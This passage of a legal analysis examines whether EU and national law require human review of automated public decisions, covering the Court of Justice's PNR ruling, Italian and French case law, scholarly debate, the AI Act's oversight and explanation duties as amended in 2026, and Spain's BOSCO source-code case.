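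The Court found a serious interference with the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, because the software screens everyone, whether or not they are under suspicion. Under Article 52(1), such an interference must be proportionate, so it has to be suitable for its purpose and go no further than strictly necessary. This requirement was difficult to meet because human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software had been wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified.

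The Court still upheld the directive, but it reasoned that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. It then set out what the check involves:

- Member states must give reviewers clear rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match is genuine and free of discrimination.
- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
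- If nothing in the review supports a reasonable suspicion, or there is reason to believe the result is discriminatory, the unit must not pass the match on.
- The authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where it differs from the software's, and may not take a seriously adverse decision based on the automated processing alone.

The Court also held that the units may not use self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It added that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had reported a match. The human check could then be pointless, and passengers might be unable to challenge a discriminatory result, which would deprive them of their right to an effective remedy under Article 47.

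The scope of this restriction is disputed. Galetta and Hofmann say the passage is arguably an aside, and read it as excluding only technology that humans can't review, rather than all machine learning. The Court's wording partly supports them, because a model that developers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria. But a frozen model can be just as opaque, so the Court's concern about Article 47 would remain.

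Passengers also gained a right to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether to sue. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria at that stage, but once a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

The Court derived all this from the directive's wording and from Articles 7, 8, 21 (non-discrimination), 47 and 52(1), not from human dignity or Article 41. This limits the judgment's reach, because much of the case for human review rested on the software's poor record. If the software were wrong about only one person in a thousand, proportionality would hardly require the same checks, although the directive still would.

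Articles 7 and 8 help the tenant because, unlike Article 41, they bind her city when it processes her data under the GDPR. She could argue that scoring every household each month is proportionate only if someone properly checks the flags, especially if many are wrong. A court might answer that a benefits check is less intrusive than police screening of all air passengers. Her argument is still stronger than one based on dignity, because it rests on rights that apply to the scoring and on reasoning the Court has already used.

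### Italian and French courts

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, based a requirement for human involvement on ordinary administrative law. The cases arose from a 2015 school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and nobody could tell them why.

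In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Consiglio di Stato accepted that automation suits large, repetitive procedures, but held that an algorithm used this way is an administrative rule in mathematical form. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, explains that the algorithm must therefore be knowable. People and judges must be able to learn, in language they can understand, who designed it, how it works and which data it gives priority to. The court also held that officials can't leave discretion to software. They must exercise it when they design the rules, which must provide for even unlikely cases.

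In a passage quoted by Nicotra and Varone (2019), a regional tribunal in Rome had gone further, objecting to handing such a procedure to an entirely impersonal mechanism that could not assess individual cases. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) upheld one of the tribunal's rulings against the ministry, but not this broad objection. According to AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*, the judges thought authorities should in principle be encouraged to use computerised procedures, and saw no reason to confine algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion.

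Instead they set conditions. An algorithm must be knowable and free of discrimination, and it must not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects someone. A person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The court called this principle "non-exclusivity" and took it from Article 22 of the GDPR. It also connected knowability with Article 41 of the Charter. Italian teachers therefore have a fairly firm claim to human involvement, but it comes mainly from the GDPR, whose exceptions allow a legislature to authorise full automation.

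A claim to a human decision-maker may also depend on how a court classifies the decision. Marongiu reports in *Italian Latium Regional Administrative Tribunal, Decision no. 8384, 16 may 2023* that the tribunal in Rome treated the software that assigns substitute teachers as part of the ministry's role as an employer. Disputes about the software now go to the ordinary courts, which don't usually apply the principles of administrative law.

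By contrast, a 2018 French statute allowed authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators argued that the government was handing its rule-making power to machines that would write their own rules. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they come into force, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance.

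That reasoning also set the limit. An authority must keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that it can explain to someone in detail how the algorithm treated their case. It therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the changes. Nor can it rely solely on an algorithm if secrecy prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, or if the algorithm processes sensitive data. If someone appeals to the authority, it must make a new decision that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone. A French taxpayer could thus receive an automated bill and reach a human by objecting. The restriction on self-revising algorithms resembles the one in *Ligue des droits humains*, but it protects the authority's control over its rules without requiring an official to look at each case first.

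### Statutes that permit full automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion and no margin of assessment. In German law, a margin of assessment is an authority's freedom to interpret vague legal conditions with limited review by the courts. The German legislature thus wrote the argument from discretion into law.

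Tax and social security have their own rules. The tax code lets software assess taxes unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. An entry in the free-text field of a tax return counts as a reason, so taxpayers can bring in an official by explaining something the form doesn't cover. The social code, which also governs procedure for housing benefit, has a similar rule. It adds that an authority using automation must consider relevant facts the person supplies that the automatic procedure would miss. An unexplained second adult would be a good reason to involve an official, so a German office could hardly justify suspending the tenant's payments by software alone. However, the general act lets authorities skip the hearing when they issue decisions by automatic means, which removes a safeguard where people may need it most.

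Sweden is more permissive. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lets a single official, several officials together or an automated process take a decision, and makes no exception for decisions that involve discretion. Authorities must still let people comment on the evidence and give them reasons, but the Act doesn't require a human to carry out any part of the procedure. It is doubtful whether such a general permission contains the safeguards that the GDPR requires of a law authorising automated decisions.

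In Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, most decisions on individual taxpayers and housing benefit applications are already fully automated, according to research cited by Galetta and Hofmann. But deciding an application from income records is much closer to the tax bill than to the tenant's suspension, because the applicant is not suspected of wrongdoing.

These statutes count against the view that the Charter implies a general right to a human decision-maker. If the Charter implied such a right, every automated tax or customs bill under EU law would be open to challenge. The Court of Justice does not appear to have struck down any national statute on this ground.

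### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq doubts that such a right would be a good idea even if a legislature created it. His article covers state decisions that give people benefits or impose burdens, and it opens with a case much like the tenant's. A woman in Arkansas lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it.

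The natural conclusion is that everyone needs such a person. Before testing it, Huq asks what the right would mean. People choose a model's design and training data, so every automated decision already has some human input. The right makes sense only as a claim to human judgment at a particular moment, after the software has classified someone. He then looks for a reason why the timing should matter, and considers four:

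- **Accuracy.** Machines can often classify and predict with fewer errors than people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who took over had a far lower success rate.
- **The individual's interests**, mainly in taking part in the decision and offering reasons.
- **The quality of the decision**, meaning whether the state considers each person individually and gives a reasoned judgment.
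- **Wider effects on society**, such as shifts in social power.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He is also unconvinced that machines are less transparent than people, since nobody can inspect an official's brain either. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgment, or where there is no measurable proxy for what the authority wants to know. Elsewhere, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a fraud risk score calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people scored at 80% risk have committed fraud. Huq uses the word more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

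Huq adds in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals to human reviewers can increase the number of errors. Suppose that software marks 1,000 exams and gets 100 wrong. Twenty students whose marks are too low appeal, and so do fifty wealthy students whose low marks are correct. The reviewers fix 15 of the 20 mistakes but also wrongly raise 25 of the 50 correct marks. There are now 110 wrong marks, and wealthy students have gained most. Huq therefore wants review to focus on the tool's overall performance.

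The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* is sympathetic, and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. Galetta and Hofmann also think an authority might sometimes be obliged to automate to fulfil its duties. Solove and Matsumi disagree with Huq about what machines can do, but they differ less than it seems, because Huq also excludes morally charged decisions. The main dispute is over how many public decisions are morally charged. Calculating a tax isn't, but cutting off a family's rent money on suspicion probably is, at least if the law leaves the office a choice.

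Calibration also can't replace examining an individual case. If the tenant's score of 87 were a perfectly calibrated probability, 13 out of every 100 households with that score would have done nothing wrong, and she would be entitled to show that hers is one of them. Huq's proposal is most useful against errors that affect thousands of people, where individual rights are weakest. But the tenant could hardly prove poor calibration from her own file, so she would depend on a regulator or a court to obtain the figures. His argument leaves Article 22 and the right to a hearing intact as existing law, but it weakens the claim that basic principles of fairness require a human in every case.

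### Koulu's criticism of human control

Huq asks whether people should have a right to a human decision, while Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, asks whether human control works as a safeguard. In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), Koulu examined three EU policy documents from 2018 and 2019, including the ethics guidelines, to infer the problem they assume from the solution they propose.

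Koulu found that the documents describe AI as if it acted by itself and threatened human autonomy, and then offer human oversight as the remedy. They hardly mention the people who design, buy and introduce the systems. They also do not discuss whether overseers can do the job, when they should step in or what expertise they need, although research on automation had long shown that people are poor at monitoring machines. Koulu calls the focus on human control "insufficient and misguided". She suspects that the human is there largely to make automated decisions look legitimate, and that the blame for errors may fall on the official closest to the machine. She also notes that the Commission's 2018 strategy seeks solutions in product liability and data protection and leaves out administrative and procedural law.

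The tenant's case fits this description well. Her official would have to answer for the suspension, although others chose the software, set the threshold at 80 and gave him no way to see what the score was based on. Koulu warns that once the law adopts human oversight as its standard safeguard, it becomes harder to ask whether oversight protects anyone. After the AI Act had passed, Verfassungsblog (2025) made the related argument that keeping a human in the loop may reproduce the division between human and machine that technology regulation is based on.

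One reply is that legitimacy matters too. Koulu herself cites the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. An official who signs a decision can be questioned about it, and a court can hold the authority responsible. This is a good reason to have someone answer for a decision, but that person could equally be the head of the office who approved the software.

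*Ligue des droits humains* contains a better reply. The CJEU required clear criteria and records, and it required member states to give the units the staff and equipment they need to carry out their reviews, rather than assuming that a human's presence would be enough to catch the errors. The tenant's official had no criteria for judging a flag and no means of examining the basis for it. If a court applied the same standard to benefits, the office could not satisfy it by pointing out that he was involved.

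## The duties in the EU's AI Act

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice decided what a human check must involve for one kind of software. The AI Act sets requirements in advance for a long list of AI uses, including decisions on public benefits. It binds the companies that build AI systems as well as the authorities that use them. It therefore covers the supplier of the fraud software used in the tenant's case, although her right to good administration doesn't apply against that supplier. But the duties that would help her most don't apply yet, and she could enforce few of them herself.

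Under the Act, the provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system. A public authority can be either, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text. In the tenant's case, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. A city that commissioned a scoring model and ran it under its own name would be both.

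In *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, the European Commission justifies the Act partly on the grounds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque AI system has put someone at an unfair disadvantage, for example in an application for a public benefit. The Commission considers the protection under existing law insufficient.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI safety components of products, such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers the examination of visa and asylum applications and several kinds of police work. The fraud software probably belongs on the list, since the office stops payments based on its scores.

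The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't cover some software that can do just as much harm. Annex III does not mention the selection of tax returns for audit, and under recital 59, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings don't count as policing tools. A rule that officials write entirely by hand, such as "flag every file with an undeclared second adult", isn't AI under the Act, because an AI system has to infer how to produce its outputs. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed averaging formula, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

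Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that are on the list, if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available for four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of human work that is already complete, such as polishing the language of a finished letter
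- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by searching, indexing or translating documents

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A fraud score does this, so the supplier couldn't avoid the rules by calling its software a preparatory tool that only picks files for checking.

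An assistant that drafts decisions is harder to classify. Suppose that the benefits office buys one that runs on a large language model and can do several jobs:

| What the assistant does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the post and translates foreign payslips | No | These are procedural or preparatory tasks |
| Rewords a letter after the official has decided and written down his reasons | No | It improves work that a person has completed |
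| Summarises the file before the official decides | Unclear | The task is preparatory, but an omission could change the outcome |
| Recommends a suspension and drafts the decision | Almost certainly | It influences the outcome and probably involves profiling |

The summary is the difficult case. Article 6(3), on its most natural reading, exempts a tool that only does preparatory work. But the exemption is based on the assumption that the tool has no real influence on the decision, and a summary that left out the brother's departure could lead to the tenant losing her benefit. If the summary also rated her credibility, the assistant would be profiling her and the exemption would no longer apply.

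The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It has to document this assessment, show it to regulators on request and register the system in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, shortened the database entry. A provider still has to name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds. The legislature thought this more proportionate for systems that pose little risk, but the shorter entry makes mistakes harder to spot. If a provider wrongly exempts its system, the office won't think it has to tell anyone, so the people affected may never find out that there was something to challenge.

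An office can also turn a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system by adapting it to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 25 can then make the office the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended article, the original supplier must help with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers can easily write this into their terms of use, so an office that adapts a chatbot anyway may become responsible for a model it can't examine.

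The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples. The guidance was still a draft in August, but Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised organisations to study it.

### Oversight: what suppliers and authorities must do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

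- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

These requirements would improve on what the tenant's official had. The number 87 is hard to interpret correctly when the software shows nothing else, so the supplier would probably have to display the register entry as well.

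Like the 2019 guidelines, Article 14 requires only that people be able to intervene. Its only requirement on automation bias is that the system enable overseers to remain aware of it, so a supplier might argue that an on-screen warning is enough. Experiments could test whether such warnings change what officials do.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the public office using the system. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the office must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A claimant who first learns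 of her score seven months after it was produced may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

*Ligue des droits humains* required clear criteria for reviewers, but the Act leaves much of this open. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the Commission's draft for putting little emphasis on the responsibilities of overseers in public services. Article 26 partly answers this by requiring capable staff, but it doesn't specify when they must intervene or how many cases one person can handle, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An office that gave one official two hundred flagged cases a day would have trouble showing that he had the necessary support, but it would have to show this only if a regulator took up the case.

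A more general duty covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. From February 2025, organisations had to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, so organisations now only have to take measures that support AI literacy and needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislature thought a stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small companies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that businesses now run less risk if an individual falls short. The same is true of a benefits office. Until Article 26 applies, the Act sets no firm standard of competence for the official who judges fraud flags.

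The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person in camera footage of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities have the most obvious uses for such systems, so the rule may not bind the most likely users.

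### Transparency: who receives which information

Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers rather than the public. The provider must make the system clear enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where applicable, how well it works for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. The official handling the tenant's case would learn how often the score is wrong, but the tenant would not, because nothing in Article 13 entitles her to see the instructions.

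Article 26(11) would require the office to notify her. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell them that they are "subject to the use" of the system. Unlike the GDPR's duty to inform people about automated decisions, this one covers decision support, so it applies even when an official signs the decision. According to recital 93, the notice should also mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The article doesn't set a time for the notice, so the office might put it in a leaflet when someone first applies and leave it out of the letter that stops the payments. For policing systems, the data protection directive for the police applies instead, and it lets member states delay, restrict or omit information to protect investigations.

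Of these transparency duties, only those in Article 50 already apply to authorities in practice. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whatever the system's risk class. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Angene's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has published guidance on the scope and exceptions of Article 50, and that there is a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content.

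These duties don't require anyone to tell the tenant about her fraud score, since she never interacts with the scoring software. Nor do they require anyone to tell her that a language model drafted her letter, because deployers only have to disclose AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a letter to one claimant doesn't do that. If she asked the chatbot on the city's website why her money had stopped, the law would require that she be made aware she was talking to a machine.

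### Extra duties for public bodies

Article 27 requires a public body to assess how an Annex III system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The duty also applies to private companies that provide public services, but it does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also set out the arrangements for human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

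The tenant's office would have had to consider households with short-term guests and what happens to a family whose rent money stops by mistake. It would probably have noticed that its officials couldn't see why a score was high. But Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk. An office that found a serious risk of wrongful suspensions could still use the system under this article, as long as it reported the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. The office doesn't have to consult claimants either.

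The 2026 amendment lets authorities reuse relevant parts of any impact assessment they have already made under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire. This will save small authorities a lot of work. But they may copy their data protection answers and overlook issues that data protection law doesn't cover, such as whether claimants get a hearing before a suspension.

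Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in a public EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, with a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. Under Article 26, an authority may not use a high-risk system that isn't in the database. A journalist could look up the tenant's city and see that its benefits office scores claimants, which the letter to the tenant didn't mention. Some countries also have national registers.

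Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entries are also shorter and leave out the summary of the fundamental rights assessment. A visa applicant like R.N.N.S. therefore couldn't use the database to check whether software had assessed his application as a risk. The police need to keep some methods secret, but it is less obvious why the existence of a tool that sorts visa files must also be secret.

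### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late and many countries hadn't set up their regulators in time.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 50, on chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with time until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks for generators already on the market |
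| Registration (Article 49), complaints (Article 85) and explanations (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but registration and explanations depend on high-risk rules that start later |
| Classification, Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems, including benefits software | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification, Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
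| Large EU databases, such as those for visas and border control, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rules for older systems. The Act generally applies to the operators of an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the high-risk rules take effect. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

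The grace period covers all copies of the same software model. If one city installs a fraud system in November 2027, another could buy the same system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A new product that first reaches the market in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Authorities therefore have some reason to buy older designs. It is unclear whether retraining a system on new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it doesn't, a supplier could keep changing how the software scores people without losing the grace period.

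The missing standards would turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into requirements engineers can test. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and a provider follows it, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. White & Case noted that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development when the amendment took effect in July 2026. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has produced its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, but following it doesn't give a provider the same legal presumption. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, with particular attention to local authorities, but sets no date for them.

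A standard can specify what must appear on the screen next to a score, but it is much less suited to deciding how long an official needs for each file, because that depends on the office's staffing. Even a complete set of standards would therefore leave the most important part of oversight to each authority.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions.

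The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so this right can fill the gap that a cursory signature leaves in the GDPR. An honest explanation to the tenant might read:

> Our software gave your file a fraud-risk score of 87 because the address register showed a second adult at your address. Our official suspended your payments because of this score and made no further enquiries.

The last sentence would give her the evidence she needs to argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful and that Article 22 of the GDPR applied after all. The office can't easily avoid both laws, because she has a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the official only rubber-stamped the score, and under Article 86 if he weighed it properly. The office could still claim that it used the score only to choose her file for checking and did not base its decision on it.

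It is doubtful whether an affected person can already use Article 86. The legislature postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. *Article 86*, an annotated edition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date. On this reading, the right to an explanation applies sixteen months before Article 13, which is supposed to make outputs clear enough for an office to explain them. Until Article 13 applies, an office that wanted to explain a score would have to rely on its contract or on the supplier's goodwill.

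The office could make two arguments against this reading. The first is that Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, belongs to the postponed Section 1, so no benefits software is legally "high-risk" until December 2027 and Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. The tenant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature rewrote dozens of provisions without postponing Article 86.

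The rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Its wording exempts operators from the whole Act except the outright bans, not just from the postponed sections. Every high-risk system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so the exemption, read literally, leaves the tenant without a right under Article 86 until August 2030, unless the supplier significantly changes the software after the high-risk rules take effect. A court might read it more narrowly, since an office can explain a decision without redesigning the software. But a recital to the amendment states that such systems can stay in use without "any additional obligations", which favours the office. For now, the tenant would do better to rely on the GDPR and national law.

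The Court of Justice could clarify the scope of Article 86 in two Bulgarian cases. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the EU, 2025), a court in Sofia must decide a dispute between a phone company and a customer over unpaid bills. It sent the Court of Justice seventeen questions, including whether the customer may learn which algorithm calculated the invoices and whether judges can demand the source code. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks that neither case can succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both have problems beyond timing. One problem in the Yettel case is that phone bills aren't on the Annex III list.

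The other case, C-245/25, matters more to public authorities. According to EU Law Radar, the referring court asks whether the right is satisfied if an expert has verified the AI's result using their own skills and experience. If so, a benefits office might tell a claimant only that an official had checked the score. The wording of Article 86 suggests this wouldn't be enough, since the claimant still wouldn't know the main elements of the decision. The Court doesn't appear to have ruled in either case.

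An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right to explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) calls the right a "central pillar" of responsible AI use, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

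AlgoSoc's objection to the narrow scope is fair, and the exemption in Article 6(3) narrows the scope further. The comparison with the GDPR is less convincing for public administration, because Article 86 also covers decisions that an official signs.

### Duties to regulators and rights for individuals

Apart from Article 86, the Act gives individuals very little they can use by themselves. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that this includes organisations, so a tenants' association could complain about the software without finding a victim first. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority has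 to tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it ignores them for three months.

The notice under Article 26 comes closest to being another individual right, because the deployer owes it to specific people. The tenant could therefore argue that a court must enforce this duty for her benefit. No court seems to have decided this. The same argument would be much harder to make about Article 14, which governs how a company designs its product.

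Defenders of this approach can point out that regulators can deal with large-scale errors that individual rights don't address. A regulator can demand the documentation, have the software tested, and order changes to it or stop its use. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get documents that a single claimant couldn't. Under the 2026 amendment, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. Some public bodies have a different regulator, such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions.

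The critics' strongest point is that these duties depend on regulators having the staff and the will to act against other parts of the state. For systems like the one in the tenant's case, nobody outside the company has to check the design before it goes on sale, because the Act requires outside assessment only for some biometric systems and regulated products. Each member state decides how far its regulator can fine public authorities, as under the GDPR. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions against traders that break the Act, but a benefits office that applies public law is probably not a trader.

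A regulator that found the fraud software unlawful could make the office stop using it, but couldn't give the tenant her money back. She would still have to object to the suspension under national law. In that objection, a breach of Article 26, once it applies, could be good evidence that the office didn't examine her case carefully.

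## What governments must tell the public about their algorithms

Most of the rights covered so far belong to the person a decision affects. The tenant can ask for her register entry and her score, but her neighbour can't, and neither can a journalist who wants to know how often the fraud software is wrong. The public database under Article 49 of the AI Act will help outsiders a little once the duty to register benefits software applies. To learn more, they need a right that doesn't depend on having a case of their own.

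The tenant would benefit from such a right too. She could learn from a published test report that the office scores claimants, and how often the software wrongly flags people with short-term guests. But the rules on hearings, reasons and personal data don't oblige the office to publish one. Public access depends on other laws, which give people the right to see official documents and require authorities to publish information without waiting for a request.

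### Rights to see official documents

Article 42 of the Charter gives EU citizens, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in a member state, a right of access to the documents of EU bodies. Unlike the Article 41 right to see one's own file, it requires no personal stake. Regulation 1049/2001 sets out the details for the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Applicants needn't give reasons, and the regulation covers content in any medium, which arguably includes software. An institution can refuse access on grounds including public security and a company's commercial interests. It must still disclose commercial information if there is an overriding public interest, but this exception doesn't apply to public security.

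A dispute about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection at borders, shows the limits of public access. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked the funding agency for the project's documents. In 2021 the EU's General Court held that the agency should have released more of the general material on ethics and law, but could withhold information about the technology. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023.

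Article 42 doesn't bind the tenant's city, so a journalist there would have to use national freedom-of-information law. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds public authorities in all EU countries, offers some support. In a 2016 case against Hungary, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that freedom of expression can include a right to official information. But the information must be of public interest and already available. The person asking must also want it for public debate and act as a watchdog, as journalists, researchers and campaign groups do. A tenant who only wants her money back might not qualify.

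### BOSCO: the source code of a Spanish subsidy program

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity bills. They apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program run by the government. BOSCO checks whether they meet the legal conditions and reports the result without giving reasons. The company has to follow that result.

Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors Spanish public institutions, said it had found errors in BOSCO, such as refusing the discount to widows and asking large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require. In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. The ministry didn't reply. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to hand over everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

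Civio sued for the code and lost twice. The lower courts accepted the copyright argument and added other grounds, mainly public security. Government experts had warned that attackers could search the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach databases with sensitive details, such as who was disabled or had suffered domestic violence. The state also argued that nobody needed the code, since BOSCO was only a tool and anyone refused a discount could challenge the refusal.

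Civio won its case in Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) on 11 September 2025, seven years after its request for access. The court accepted in *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) that copyright and security can limit access, but held that an authority must weigh them against the public interest in each case.

- **Copyright** mainly lets creators recover their investment. The state had written BOSCO itself to carry out a public task, so this purpose carried little weight. The ministry could reduce any remaining risk by making Civio promise not to share or reuse the code.
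- **Security** experts had described a risk that comes with disclosing any program's code. If that were enough, no authority would ever have to disclose source code. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also uncover flaws, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

The court also rejected the idea that BOSCO was a mere tool, because its result determines who gets the discount. Applicants don't learn the reasons, so they can't easily spot a mistake, and the program repeats each mistake in every similar case. Civio already had a description of how BOSCO was supposed to work, but it needed the code to check whether the program applied the conditions in the law.

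Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a key precedent. The judges said that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, which is narrower than a general right to see it. They relied on the Spanish constitution and transparency law, and used Article 42 of the Charter only to interpret them. They also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority checking such programs. Once one exists, a ministry could argue that outsiders have less need to see the code.

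### SyRI: a fraud system that nobody could check

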